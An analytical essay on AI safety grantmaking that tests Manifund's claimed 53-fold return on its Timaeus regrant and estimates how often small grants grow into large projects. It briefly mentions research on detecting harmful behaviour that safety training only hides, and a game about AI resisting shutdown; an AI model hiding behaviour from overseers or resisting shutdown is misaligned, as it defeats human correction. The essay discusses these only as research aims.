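Timaeus, where four of Resolution's seven founders worked, is Manifund's favourite example of a small grant that succeeded. In August 2023 its researchers had a plan but no research funding. Four regrantors gave them $143,000, and less than three years later the group became part of an organisation with a $160 million grant. Manifund (2026) calculates that this success alone would more than repay everything its regrantors have given away. The result depends heavily on the method of calculation and on what would have happened if the regrantors had refused.

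### What Timaeus studies

Training a neural network means adjusting millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the network makes few errors. Many different settings of the weights can produce exactly the same behaviour. Ordinary statistical theory mostly assumes that each setting produces different behaviour, and singular learning theory is the mathematics of models for which that assumption is false.

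The theory's main tool is the local learning coefficient, which Timaeus' *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp* describes as a measure of how much the weights must change before the model behaves differently. A low coefficient means that many changes make no difference and the network's solution is simple, while a high one means that most small changes spoil the result and the solution is complex.

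The theory also predicts which of two solutions a learner will favour. Roughly, it favours the one with the lower value of

*n* × *L* + *λ* × log *n*

where *n* is the number of training examples, *L* is the average error and *λ* is the local learning coefficient. Suppose a simple solution has an error of 0.10 and a coefficient of 50, while a complex one has an error of 0.08 and a coefficient of 200. With 10,000 examples, the simple solution wins by 1,461 to 2,642. With 100,000, the complex one wins by 10,303 to 10,576. So a learner may switch from one way of solving a problem to another as it sees more data. Strictly, the formula describes an idealised learner, and researchers have to check by experiment how far real training resembles it.

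Timaeus's agenda, developmental interpretability, is to look for such changes while a network trains. This could matter for safety because two models can give the same answers in every test but work them out differently. Safety training might remove a harmful behaviour from one model and only hide it in the other, and Timaeus hopes to use its measurements to tell the two apart.

### From a six-month trial to Resolution

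Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, had proposed the agenda before the regrant, and a 2023 summit on it drew about 40 people in person and 140 online. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) lists a $20,000 speculation grant to the summit's organisers. The regrantors paid for six months of research to find out whether the agenda was viable.

The researchers expected to find that networks learn through sudden changes, like water freezing. They found such changes in very small models, but larger models changed more gradually, and the group began to speak of developmental stages instead. In its report on its first four months, Timaeus concluded that enough important structure forms in these stages to make the agenda viable. The researchers were judging their own idea, but they had tested a specific claim and revised it, and trial grants should fund that kind of work.

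The table shows the main grants that followed.

| Date | Funder | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Four Manifund regrantors | $143,000 |
| Late 2023 | SFF and Lightspeed Grants | $455,000 |
| 2024 | SFF | $343,000 |
| 2024 | Donors on Manifund | $81,000 |
| 2025 | SFF | $276,000, of which $206,000 was a matching pledge |
| 2025 | Coefficient Giving | about $3.5M |
| July 2026 | Coefficient Giving, to Resolution | $108M firm, up to $52M more on conditions |

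Manifund attributes the whole $455,000 to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), but $29,400 of it came through Lightspeed Grants, a separate programme with Jaan Tallinn as its largest funder. The 2024 SFF figure is from the fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024). For 2025, Manifund counts grants of $2 million and $1.5 million from Coefficient. The smaller is presumably the $1,557,000 recorded in *Timaeus — Operating Expenses* (2025) by Good Ventures, Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation.

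Timaeus's progress was less smooth than it looks in the table. In 2024 it asked donors on Manifund for $670,000 to apply its methods to practical safety problems, and raised 12% of that. Adam Gleave, one of the donors, was impressed by the team but hadn't had time to study the research in depth. He was somewhat sceptical of the approach, because other elegant theories of neural networks had explained little. But he expected the researchers to notice if they reached a dead end and move on to something useful.

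Jesse Hoogland, a co-founder of Timaeus, reported in August 2026 on the four projects in that appeal. The team skipped one of them. It also did not build its proposed detector for hidden behaviours, though someone else succeeded with a closely related method. Work on a third project, a new kind of safety test, contributed to a later paper, but the team did not publish the test itself. The fourth project led to a position paper and then to a paper at a major conference in 2026. By early 2025 the team had also got its measurements to work on models with billions of weights.

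So a small grant did help an agenda grow. Timaeus had the equivalent of 6.5 full-time staff in 2024, and Shallow Review's *Learning dynamics and developmental interpretability* now estimates that 10 to 50 people work on the agenda across the field. The effect on safety is harder to judge. When Murfet and Hoogland helped found Resolution, they conceded that no alignment theory nonprofit, including Timaeus, had yet influenced the most advanced models.

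### The 53-fold return

Manifund values the grants to Timaeus as if they had been investments in a startup. Timaeus raised $599,700 in 2023. Resolution raised $160 million in 2026, and Manifund credits Timaeus with 20% of that, or $32 million, which is 53 times what Timaeus raised in 2023. At that rate, the regrantors' $143,000 would have grown to $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million that the whole regranting programme had given away.

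The comparison works only if donors bought the same share of the project each year, as Manifund acknowledges. Suppose they bought 20% each time. Timaeus would then be worth $3 million in 2023, when donors gave $600,000, and $160 million in 2026, when they gave $32 million (the match with the size of the grant is a coincidence). That is a 53-fold rise, but the first donors' stake would grow less because each later sale of new shares dilutes it. After three more yearly rounds, they would own about 51% of their original share (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Their return would be 27-fold, making the $143,000 worth $3.9 million, which no longer repays the programme.

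The general formula is

return = *c* × *G* / *R* × (1 − *s*)³

where *c* is the share of the later grant credited to Timaeus, *G* is that grant, *R* is the money raised in 2023 and *s* is the share sold each year. To repay $5.2 million, the return has to be at least 36.4. With Manifund's other figures, that requires *s* to be no more than about 12%. The table shows what happens when the assumptions change.

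| Assumption | Return | Value of the $143,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Manifund's figures, ignoring dilution | 53-fold | $7.6M |
| Only the firm $108M counts | 36-fold | $5.15M |
| Later donors buy 20% each year | 27-fold | $3.9M |
| Both of these | 18-fold | $2.6M |
| Timaeus gets 10% of the credit, ignoring dilution | 27-fold | $3.8M |
| Timaeus gets 50% of the credit, ignoring dilution | 133-fold | $19.1M |
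| The regrants are a separate first round, and later donors buy 20% each time | 92-fold | $13.1M |

The last row is in Manifund's favour. Manifund combines all of 2023's donations, which gives SFF's later money the same return as the regrantors' earlier money. If the regrantors had bought a fifth of the project for $143,000 before SFF arrived, they would have got a much lower price, and their return would be large even after four rounds of dilution. Equally defensible calculations therefore give returns from 18-fold to 92-fold, even if the 20% figure is accepted.

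Manifund calls the 20% conservative because about half the founding team came from Timaeus. But Coefficient was also paying for Geoffrey Irving's reputation, his team's research on debate, and a large budget for automated research. Some of Resolution's money supports agendas with no connection to Timaeus. *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* describes plans to study trust and the foundations of game theory. Its author doubts that the work will be very useful if superintelligence comes soon.

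The 2025 grants are better evidence about singular learning theory because Coefficient gave them to Timaeus alone. The same arithmetic gives a return of about six for that year, before dilution. Almost all of the 53 comes from the merger.

A bigger problem is that the size of a grant mostly reflects what the work costs, while the price of an investment is a forecast of what a company will produce. An investor who pays $32 million for a fifth of a company expects the company to earn more than that, but donors buy nothing they can sell. If Resolution could do the same research for $80 million, the world would be better off, but Manifund's method would halve the return on the first regrant. Manifund's figure shows that a very large funder came to trust these researchers, which is some evidence of the regrantors' judgement of people, but it doesn't measure what the research has achieved.

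### What grew in the other cases

Manifund lists several other successes from its first regranting programme. In some, a research agenda grew, but in others it was mainly a career, a tool or an organisation that grew.

| Recipient | Regrants | What followed | What grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia | $2,500, July 2023 | Software that DeepMind and Anthropic use | A tool for an existing agenda |
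| Joseph Bloom | $25,000, July 2023 | A software library and a senior government job | A career and a tool |
| Robert Long | $7,200, October 2023 | Eleos AI, which has raised over $2M | An organisation, for an agenda Long already had |
| ChinaTalk | $38,000, 2023–24 | Five full-time staff | An organisation |
| WMDP benchmark | $190,000, January 2024 | The standard test in its subfield | A tool |
| Apollo Research | $335,000, August to December 2023 | Growth from eight people to about forty | An agenda and an organisation |

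Neuronpedia began as a game about the insides of neural networks. Its creator, Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, turned it into a public site where researchers can look up and test the parts that sparse autoencoders find in a model. They can now search more than 50 million of these parts. Neuronpedia had received no money before the $2,500 grant, and in 2024 SFF recommended $133,000 for the organisation behind it. Lin didn't start the research agenda, but he gave the people working on it a tool they would otherwise have had to build themselves. A tool like this can be valuable even if the team behind it stays very small, so an organisation's size is a poor guide to whether the grant succeeded.

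Bloom had been an independent researcher for six months when he received the $25,000, which paid for six more. He released SAE Lens, a library for training and studying sparse autoencoders, and worked with DeepMind on a large public collection of them. He now leads work on model transparency at the UK's AI Security Institute. SFF's 2023 list also includes $52,000 for Bloom through Lightspeed Grants, so Manifund wasn't the only funder interested in him that year.

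Long was already a leading expert on AI consciousness when Joel Becker paid for five weeks of his time. A year later he founded Eleos AI, which carried out the first welfare evaluation of an advanced model that a company had officially commissioned, on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. If Becker's $7,200 is credited with all of the $2 million that Eleos has raised, the return is about 278 times the grant, or five times the return on the Timaeus regrant. Few people would conclude that it was a five times better grant. Long evidently found the money very useful, but a five-week stipend can't be the whole cause of an organisation he started a year later.

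WMDP is a set of about 3,600 questions that test whether a model has knowledge useful for biological, chemical or cyber attacks. A doctoral student and an undergraduate ran the project, and the regrant paid consultants to write questions. Researchers on unlearning, which means removing dangerous knowledge from a trained model, adopted WMDP as their standard benchmark. A benchmark can give a scattered subfield a common measure of progress, and this one needed only one payment, although the $190,000 regrant was larger than a small grant.

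Apollo is the weakest case for crediting small grants, as Manifund recognises. Open Philanthropy and SFF had put in about $2 million before Manifund's regrantors gave $335,000. SFF's 2023 list shows about $880,000 for Apollo from SFF, Lightspeed and a related fund, though this may overlap with the $2 million. Manifund guesses that Apollo raised around $20 million from investors in 2026, and on that basis estimates that the regrant has returned about ten times its value. But an organisation with $2 million and eight staff in 2023 would very probably have survived without Manifund.

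ChinaTalk, which reports on China and AI, shows how much a grant's apparent success can depend on when it is assessed. In *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor*, Becker noted that most of his first grantees had since received significant money from others, with ChinaTalk the notable exception. It has since received funding from Coefficient and two other funders. Its founder used the regrants to do less paid consulting, which may have mattered more than the size of the grants suggests.

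### Would someone else have paid?

Another funder did pay Timaeus within months. The group had applied to SFF and Lightspeed before the regrantors gave anything, and both later said yes. Hoogland told Manifund that the regrant was the group's first funding for research and let it start "months earlier than we otherwise would have", but he didn't say that Timaeus wouldn't have existed without it.

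Lightspeed's records also suggest that some of the research would have gone ahead anyway. The programme paid out in two stages. Timaeus got nothing in the first, but a separate grant provided $31,900 at that stage for work on developmental interpretability by Liam Carroll, who later worked with Timaeus.

Counterfactual credit is the part of a result that would not have happened, or would have come later, without the grant. If *q* is the chance that another funder would have paid eventually, and *d* is the share of the project's value that the delay would have destroyed, then

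counterfactual credit = (1 − *q*) + *q* × *d*

Suppose there was an 80% chance that SFF or someone else would have funded Timaeus a few months later, and that the delay would have reduced Timaeus's value by 10%. The regrantors then deserve 28% of the credit, and Manifund's 53-fold return falls to about 15-fold. If the chance was 95% and the delay would have reduced the value by 5%, they deserve about 10% of the credit, and the return is about fivefold. Either return would still be excellent if the rest of the calculation were sound.

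The chance that SFF would have paid depended partly on the regrant. Evan Hubinger had published his reasons for funding Timaeus, and his endorsement led Ryan Kidd and Rachel Weinberg to add money. Manifund thinks the regrantors' public reasons then helped Timaeus when it applied to SFF. If so, *q* would have been lower without those reasons. A regrant can matter more as a signal than as funding. An $8,000 regrant from Neel Nanda started a review of AI safety research in 2024, and after Austin Chen mentioned it in a post, Coefficient Giving funded the rest.

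Manifund also argues that starting a safety project a few months sooner could matter greatly. It cites a forecast, *AI 2040*, that the leading AI company will be three months ahead of its rivals when it fully automates its own research. The argument holds if the project keeps its head start until then. A team that begins in August instead of November finishes its first paper earlier, but the gain disappears if everybody later has to wait for the same thing, such as a better AI model or a large funder's decision. Resolution's founders thought that automated alignment research had only recently become feasible, so an earlier start in 2023 might not have brought the merger forward.

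A delay in funding can also mean losing founders, since some who can't get money in August have taken another job by November. Murfet later gave up a tenured post to work on the agenda, and he might have been slower to do so without a funded team to join. Nobody can observe what he would have done without one, so estimates of counterfactual credit remain guesses even with a full record of the grants.

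Counterfactual credit also doesn't add up to 100%. If Timaeus needed the regrantors, SFF and Coefficient, and would have failed without any one of them, each gets full credit for its success. If either of two funders would have been enough without the other, neither gets any. *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker* (Stein-Perlman, 2026) makes the same point about funders and the people who do the work. Manifund's 20% is instead a share of a fixed total, which leaves 80% for everyone else. Multiplying that share by a counterfactual probability, as above, is a rough way to combine the two measures.

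Stein-Perlman thinks grantmakers add most value by finding or creating excellent projects, and much less by making fine distinctions between average ones. Suppose a funder's worst acceptable grant produces one unit of value per dollar. Finding a new $1 million project that produces ten units per dollar adds 9 million units beyond what the money would have produced elsewhere. Getting a project of the same size funded that produces 1.5 units per dollar adds only 500,000. By this measure Becker did well with Long, who might not have asked anyone for money. The regrantors did less to find or create Timaeus, which was already applying to other funders.

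### Waiting for someone else to pay

A funder that cares only about counterfactual credit should avoid any project that somebody else would fund. Becker tried a mild form of this. He left several projects that excited him to funders who could evaluate them more easily, and grantmakers with more expertise funded them all. This freed his small budget for projects that might otherwise have gone unfunded.

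Waiting for another funder to pay works badly when every funder does it, as in the game of chicken that Chen recalled over Apollo and Timaeus. Suppose a project is worth 10 units to each of several funders, costs 4, and needs only one of them to pay. A funder who pays gains 6. A funder who waits gains 10 if somebody else pays and nothing otherwise, so waiting is better when the chance that somebody else will pay is above 60%. If the funders all reason this way and can't talk to each other, the chance that nobody pays is 16% with two funders, 25% with three and 36% with ten.

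Adding funders therefore makes the problem worse. In practice, funders can talk to each other and reconsider later, so the usual result is months of delay while a founder raises money instead of working. Becker sometimes made small grants purely to show interest, hoping this would prompt others to act.

A small funder also loses out if it pays quickly. One commenter on Manifund's 2026 post recalled an SFF evaluator writing that they were less likely to support a project if they expected Coefficient to fund it. This is sensible for SFF's budget, since Coefficient has far more money, but the project gets its first money from a slower funder or gets less in total. Stein-Perlman calls a general policy of being the donor of last resort uncooperative, and admits to not knowing how funders should share costs. It helps when each funder has a clear niche, so that everyone knows which one should make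 a given grant.

### Funding what others have turned down

Small funders that look for projects nobody else will pay for face another danger, because other funders may have had a good reason to decline. *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* (Linch, 2023) describes cases from the Long-Term Future Fund, where Linch (Linchuan Zhang) was a manager. One academic proposed what sounded like a new line of research, but a scientist in a neighbouring field said it was routine. Another applicant had taken an earlier research grant, produced no results and never explained why. In other cases the managers found credible evidence of plagiarism or faked data. Other funders or private donors later supported many of the projects in Linch's examples.

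The LTFF usually couldn't publish its reasons for rejecting a project, because they were private, might be unfair to the applicant or would take too long to write up. Some donors made the problem worse by guessing what the fund would decide. They told one fund manager that they had funded a project because they were sure the LTFF would, and they could do it faster. In several of these cases, the LTFF had already rejected the project.

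A rejection by another funder can make a proposal much less likely to be good. Suppose 30% of the proposals that a regrantor likes are good, and that another funder accepts 80% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. Of the proposals that funder rejects, only about 10% are good, while those it never saw still have a 30% chance of being good. So a regrantor can do well with projects that nobody else has reviewed, but should be wary of ones that others have rejected.

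A small funder can't easily claim both good judgement and a large counterfactual effect. SFF and Coefficient later backed Timaeus, which is evidence that the regrantors chose well, but also that someone else would probably have funded it. If no other funder had wanted Timaeus, the regrantors could have claimed all the credit, but there would have been more reason to doubt that it was worth funding. A grant like Long's avoids this problem best, because other funders hadn't turned him down and he wasn't planning to ask them.

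Rejections can also be wrong. Linch once worried about warning signs in an applicant's history, then learned that another funder had already funded the applicant, apparently without making the same checks. None of the worries came true. Two of Becker's eight grants went to projects that Open Philanthropy had, in a complicated way, passed on.

Replying to Linch, Chen defended hits-based giving. If one of 100 projects produces 1,000 units of good, four do 100 units of harm each and the rest do nothing, funding all of them gains 600 units. But if two produce 1,000 units of good each and three do 1,000 units of harm each, funding all of them loses 1,000. Chen thinks the first case is closer to the truth, because the best projects do more good than the worst do harm. Jeff Kaufman objected that a startup investor can lose only the money invested, while a bad grant can support someone who handles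 dangerous information carelessly or alienates the people they are trying to persuade. Neither had data on how often grants cause such harm.

Funders could avoid many of these mistakes by asking each other. In 2023 the LTFF and one team at Open Philanthropy had been comparing notes for about a year, and Linch was working on something broader. Chen thought this was worthwhile for grants above about $50,000, but too slow and distracting for smaller ones. Manifund had checked with the LTFF or Lightspeed on two of its first twenty or so grants. Another commenter thought private checks were justified only in rare cases. If one manager's acquaintance has a low opinion of an applicant, that opinion could reach every funder in the field, and the applicant would never learn of it or be able to answer. Private checks would also make funders' errors more alike, but a main reason for having many small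 funders is that they make different errors.

### Paying early funders back

Manifund would like early donors to profit from backing successful projects, as early investors do. In an impact market, a donor would own a claim on the credit for a project they funded, and could sell that claim to a larger funder if the project succeeded. In such a market, the Timaeus regrantors might have sold their claims when Resolution formed and spent the proceeds on new projects.

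A commenter on Manifund's post suggested a simpler arrangement. If a small funder gives a project $50,000 and Coefficient later gives it $500,000, the first $50,000 of Coefficient's grant goes back to the small funder. Small funders would then have a reason to move quickly on projects they expect Coefficient to like, instead of avoiding them. Another commenter wanted larger funders to repay anyone who had backed an excellent project early, whether or not that backer had joined a particular round or programme. SFF already repays its Speculators on similar terms.

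Repayment at cost would do little for a small funder that expects most of its grants to fail. Suppose it makes twenty grants of $50,000, and a larger funder takes up two of the projects. The small funder gets back $100,000 of its $1 million. To recover the full amount, it would need $500,000 for each success, ten times what it paid. Each of the two projects would also end up with $50,000 less than if it had kept both grants, unless the larger funder added the difference.

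Only a buyer in an impact market would pay that much. If Coefficient had been the buyer, it would have had to pay the Timaeus regrantors $7.6 million, at Manifund's valuation, for work they had already funded. That money would fund no new research on singular learning theory. The payment would make sense only if the prospect of such payments led people to find more projects as good as Timaeus, or if the regrantors then spent the money better than Coefficient could. Manifund has tried impact markets and paying for results afterwards, and still considers the best way to fund public goods an unsolved problem.

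Such payments would also change what small funders look for. Someone whose next budget depends on selling to Coefficient will choose projects that Coefficient is likely to want, some of which it would have funded anyway. A regrantor who finds a good agenda that no large funder ever values would get nothing back.

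## How often small grants lead to something larger

Manifund's best-known regrants were selected after their results were known. An estimate of how often small grants lead to something larger has to start from a complete list of grants, including those nobody has mentioned since. Few people have tried to make one, and the fullest public attempt covers grants that are now more than seven years old.

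### The LTFF's grants of 2018 and 2019

Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, checked the results of grants from two rounds at least two years after the fund awarded them. Most came from the larger round, which gave 21 grantees $875,150 (Long-Term Future Fund, *April 2019*, 2019). Sempere searched briefly for each grantee on Google and two discussion sites. He left out five grants, worth $195,000, because of possible conflicts of interest, and sorted the other 23 by how their results compared with what one could have expected.

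| Outcome | Grants | Money | Mean grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 | $30,000 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 | $29,000 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 | $27,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 | $37,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 | $48,000 |

Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48%, did at least as well as expected, and they received about 40% of the money. Sempere puts the success rate at 30% to 40%. He found that disappointing at first, but thought it might mean the fund was taking the right amount of risk.

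The success rate is 48% if the six grants with very little information all failed, and 74% if they all succeeded. Sempere was initially inclined to treat a lack of information as failure, but when he followed up on some of the grants, he found that a few people had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find.

A grant can also do as well as expected without leading to anything larger. The fund gave $50,000 to Kocherga, a community centre in Moscow for people interested in rationality and effective altruism. Its organiser told Sempere that the grant kept it open until 2020, when it became financially independent and moved its events online. Sempere judged the grant as successful as expected, though he thought the case for the centre's impact had changed little in three years.

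Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment, did better than expected with a $39,000 grant. His videos averaged about 20,000 views before the grant, and the nine he made in the next two years averaged 107,000. Sempere estimated the cost at about 7 cents a view, or perhaps 30 cents after allowing for Miles's other income, but didn't know whether viewers went on to become researchers or donors. The fund kept supporting Miles, with a further $121,575 for a year's work, according to Zhang and colleagues. By then he had gone a year without releasing a video, so a review at that point might have rated him lower.

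Sempere didn't count how many grants led to larger funding or a lasting research agenda. His 48% therefore can't be compared with the pass rates in the earlier model of staged funding, where success meant finding an agenda worth $10 million.

He did notice that people who had already done similar work succeeded significantly more often. A funder could raise its success rate by choosing such people, without doing more good. Suppose one fund backs 100 people with strong records, and 70 succeed, 60 of whom would have succeeded without the grant. Another backs 100 unknown people, and 25 succeed, five of whom would have succeeded anyway. The first fund's success rate is nearly three times as high, but its grants led to only 10 additional successes, compared with 20 for the second.

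### Checking a fund's process

Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give to charity and recommends where, evaluated the LTFF in 2023. *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* estimates that the work took an average of about ten researcher-days per organisation, much of it spent on planning and correspondence. The researchers recommended the fund to donors and thought it had high-quality applicants, a good basic process for choosing among them, and room to use more money. They also wanted it to record its reasoning better and reply faster, and attributed both problems mainly to a rise in applications that its managers had struggled to keep up with.

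Giving What We Can was deciding where donors should send their next dollar, so its published findings don't include a success rate for past grants. It recommended the LTFF partly because it knew of no clearly better option for reducing global catastrophic risks, which could be true even if most of the fund's grants had failed. It also found no clear reason to prefer either the LTFF or Longview Philanthropy's Longtermism Fund over the other, although Longview's fund deliberately chose grants that a wide range of donors could understand. Giving What We Can therefore didn't detect any large advantage that unusual small grants might have over more conventional ones.

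Giving What We Can says in *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* that it approached eight grantmakers and charity evaluators working on catastrophic risks in 2026, but only a nuclear weapons fund was available and ready for evaluation. It plans to evaluate the Transformative AI Fund in early 2027, and won't apply its findings on the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) to the new fund because the team and scope are different. Parikh would probably agree with that decision, since he attributes the LTFF's track record mostly to the judgement of particular people in the fund's closing announcement. Even a precise success rate for the LTFF would therefore be a weak guide to the new fund.

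EA Funds has promised quarterly reports on the Transformative AI Fund that include an assessment of impact, with the first due by the end of 2026. Early reports can cover what the fund supported and how fast it replied to applicants, but they will come too early to show whether its grantees will grow. Timaeus, for example, needed about two years to get its first multimillion-dollar support.

### Manifund's reviews of its own regrants

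Manifund has published more about individual grants than most funders, including some grants it had doubts about. In 2025 Richardson discussed three favourite regrants and three that seemed less suited to the programme. The latter were the confidential pilot at Epoch AI, Hendrycks's grant to a publication at his own organisation, and $100,000 from Adam Gleave to SaferAI, which rates how well AI companies manage risk.

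Richardson worried that SaferAI's leaders were too inexperienced for how fast it was growing. If an organisation lacks management as well as money, a grant for more junior staff can make its problems worse. Gleave still supported the grant because he considered SaferAI one of very few policy groups in the European Union to have gained any traction, and because it couldn't take money from Open Philanthropy.

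None of these three regrants had failed. Chen, who edited the review, thought some of the recipients were excellent and deserved more money. He complained that in each case a very busy regrantor had given $100,000 or more to an established organisation that already had other funding. SaferAI had received its grant only a few months before the review, and Hendrycks's publication had launched two weeks before. The review therefore provides little evidence about how often small grants fail.

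One of the favourite grants had a fairly ordinary result. The 2024 review of AI safety research appeared as planned, but it got about half as many upvotes as the previous year's edition, and its author never made the glossy version meant for policymakers. Richardson would still have approved the grant knowing this. Nanda, who had paid for most of the first version, was less enthusiastic.

Manifund later tried a broader approach, which a staff member describes in *Regranting in 2026 now more than ever*. The staff member asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to look through the past regrants and rank the best in retrospect. Manifund thought Claude did a pretty good job and published Claude's first five choices and its eighth as the list of top successes.

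Having Claude rank the whole list is better than choosing examples from memory. But a ranking doesn't show how many grants succeeded, because it would have a top five even if every grant had been a disappointment. Claude may also have favoured projects with a lot written about them, as any reviewer who relies on public information would. Manifund's staff passed over the sixth and seventh choices, so the final selection was partly their own.

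The list allows a rough estimate. By June 2026, regrantors had backed 201 projects, according to Manifund. Of these, 88 received money in the cycle that began in spring 2025 and have had little time to grow, which leaves at least 113 older projects. The six entries on Manifund's list cover seven recipients, or about 6% of the older projects.

A stricter test counts a project as a large success only if it, or an organisation its recipient later founded, went on to raise at least $1 million. Timaeus, Apollo and Robert Long's Eleos AI pass, which is just under 3% of the 113 older projects. Excluding Apollo, which had already raised about $2 million before its regrants, the share is just under 2%. These figures could be too low, because other projects may have raised as much without making Manifund's list. They could also overstate the regrantors' effect, since the grants may not have caused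 the later fundraising.

### The LTFF's grantees of late 2021

Bergal and colleagues list nearly all of the LTFF's grants from the second half of 2021, which were made long enough ago for a project to have grown. The table groups the 34 grantees by how easily outsiders can track them.

| Grantees | Number | Traced to later, larger funding |
|---|---|---|
| Details withheld | 2 | Impossible to trace |
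| Anonymous or under a pseudonym | 6 | Impossible to trace |
| Named organisations, or people setting them up | 5 | 1 |
| Other named individuals | 21 | 1 |

PIBBSS received $305,000 for a new summer fellowship that brought researchers from other disciplines into AI safety. Evan Hubinger, who assessed the application, worried that the fellows might not stay in the field, but thought it was worth funding the fellowship to find out. In 2025 the SFF's evaluators recommended more than $1 million for PIBBSS, and a Manifund regrantor added $25,000 that December. So the new programme became an established organisation, but its first grant was twice the size of the largest grant counted here as small.

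The individual is John Wentworth, who later received larger grants. The LTFF had funded him earlier, so the $50,000 he received in this round continued an existing agenda.

That leaves 24 named grantees whose later funding is untraced, and some of them have very probably had more. Four are organisations or people setting them up:

- The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative received $250,000 to employ a software developer for a professor working on machine learning methods with built-in safety and fairness requirements.
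- The founder of ALTER, a new organisation in Israel, received $70,000 for six months' salary.
- The Center for Election Science received $50,000 towards its campaigns for a different voting system.
- Effective Altruism Sweden received $4,562 for a conference.

A large later grant to ALTER would be some evidence that the salary had helped to start something, but one to Effective Altruism Sweden would be almost no evidence that a conference costing less than $5,000 had done so.

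Grants to individuals are even harder to classify. One person received about $99,600 to run surveys for the Centre for the Governance of AI, which did not yet formally exist. The SFF's evaluators recommended money for the Centre in 2025, but the surveys were only one part of its work, so counting that as follow-on funding would exaggerate the grant's effect. The researchers who received $27,000 to study islands in a nuclear winter finished the work and released the results. A grant like that can achieve everything its funder wanted without needing more money.

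The rate of follow-on funding is therefore at least 6% (two of 34 grantees). Of the 23 named recipients of small grants, only Wentworth has been traced so far, and no case traced in the cohort involved a small first grant that started a new agenda. But only half of the 32 published grants were mainly about AI, and several of those paid for degrees or study. An evaluator estimating how often small grants start AI safety agendas should exclude most of the cohort, which would leave only a handful of cases.

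### What a count of projects leaves out

Someone trained on a small grant may do their best work elsewhere. Linchuan Zhang believed that Anthropic had hired some of the independent researchers whom the LTFF funded to study sparse autoencoders. The grants may have helped them get those jobs, but a reviewer looking for new organisations would find none and might record a failure. Zhang and colleagues also describe a $40,680 grant towards a master's degree at Stanford. The student published several papers, got into four of six doctoral programmes and finished early, so did not need all the money. That is a good result for a career grant, but the student already had top marks and research experience, so the fund does not deserve credit for the whole career.

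Follow-on funding can make a grant look more important than it was. Some of the grantees in Becker's *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor* who later found other funders, such as Long, already had strong reputations. A later funder may be responding to that reputation, to the same recommendations the first funder heard, or just to someone else having paid. If so, a high rate of follow-on funding shows that grantmakers agree about which people to fund, which they might do even if the research was making no progress.

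Failures are also harder to find than successes. Sempere shared his notes on each grant with some of the LTFF's managers but did not publish them, because a mistaken or harsh review could hurt someone who had taken a reasonable risk. So outsiders can't check his ratings or see what the failed projects had in common.

A few failures have become public anyway. In July 2022 the LTFF gave $100,000 to a small company for a video game about the stop button problem, the difficulty of building an AI system that won't resist being switched off. Nearly two years later there was no public sign of the game. The manager who had assessed the application called the grant bad in retrospect, but said that most early software projects end this way and that money had been unusually plentiful at the time. On a hits-based view one such failure is unremarkable, and it shows no more about how often small grants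 succeed than a single success like Timaeus does.

Researchers could answer many of these questions from the LTFF's records, but much of the information is private. In the 11 months to March 2024, 25 grantees who received $790,251 asked for anonymity, and another 13, who received $529,819, asked the fund to publish nothing about their grants. Zhang had become slightly more doubtful about anonymous grants, suspecting that some people asked for anonymity merely because a public funding source can be annoying. The fund published no narrative report on grants made after that March, so there is no public account of the managers' reasoning or the early results for its last two years of grants.

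The managers also did not follow up every grant equally. In 2019 they expected to examine past grants mainly when grantees reapplied. A new application gives a manager good reason to look closely, but this approach misses people who gave up and people who did well enough not to need the fund any more.

### How many grants it takes to get one large success

If each grant has the same independent chance *p* of becoming a large success, the chance of at least one in *n* grants is

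1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For a 90% chance, *n* has to be at least log(0.1) / log(1 − *p*). The table uses the LTFF's average grant of about $43,000 and rates of 1% and 3%, which are close to the rough figures for Manifund's older projects.

| | If 1% succeed | If 3% succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Grants needed for a 90% chance of one large success | 230 | 76 |
| Cost of those grants | $9.9M | $3.3M |
| Chance of at least one in 23 grants | 21% | 50% |
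| Chance of at least one in 34 grants | 29% | 64% |
| Large successes expected in 820 grants | 8 | 25 |

The Transformative AI Fund's $1 million of seed money would pay for about 23 grants of that size. Even if its staff choose as well as a fund with a 3% success rate, there is an even chance that none of those grants becomes a large success. At a 1% success rate, the chance of none is nearly 80%. The results of the first $1 million will therefore depend mostly on luck, which makes them a poor basis for donors to judge the fund.

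Sempere's sample of 23 grants is also far too small to distinguish between the two rates. Even if none of them had been a large success, a true rate as high as 12% would still be statistically plausible. The 34 grants of late 2021 don't settle the question either. They include one known large success, PIBBSS, but at least one large success is reasonably likely at either rate.

The successes also vary greatly in size. Timaeus alone accounts for $7.6 million at the valuation in Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026). A reviewer who picked 23 of the 201 projects at random would have an 11% chance of including Timaeus. If the sample included it, scaling up to the full programme would put the value of Timaeus-sized successes at about $66 million, nearly nine times Manifund's figure. Otherwise, the reviewer would miss what Manifund considers the programme's best grant and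 might recommend closing the programme.

Real grants aren't independent either, because the same managers choose them and they depend on the same later funders. A fund that wants a 90% chance therefore needs more grants than the formula gives, or a wider range of people choosing them.

The LTFF made more than 820 grants, enough to tell a 1% success rate from a 3% one. Reviewing them all would take one person most of a year at two hours per grant. A full year's pay would be $128,000 at the rate of the $32,000 regrant for three months' work, less than 0.4% of what the fund gave away. The reviewer would need both the private and public records, and would have to leave the newest grants for later.

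## Whether research needs a minimum size to be useful

Even a complete review of the LTFF's grants couldn't show whether the same people would have achieved more with larger grants. Studies of public science funding provide better evidence because they compare hundreds or thousands of researchers whose grants differed in size. Most find that each additional dollar produces less than the one before. But they mainly cover people with a university salary or an existing company, and many AI safety grantees have neither.

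### What larger grants buy university researchers

Fortin and Currie (2013), in *Big Science vs. Little Science*, studied 374 Canadian university researchers in three fields. All of them held grants from the same research council for running costs such as supplies, fieldwork and students' pay. Fortin and Currie assumed that

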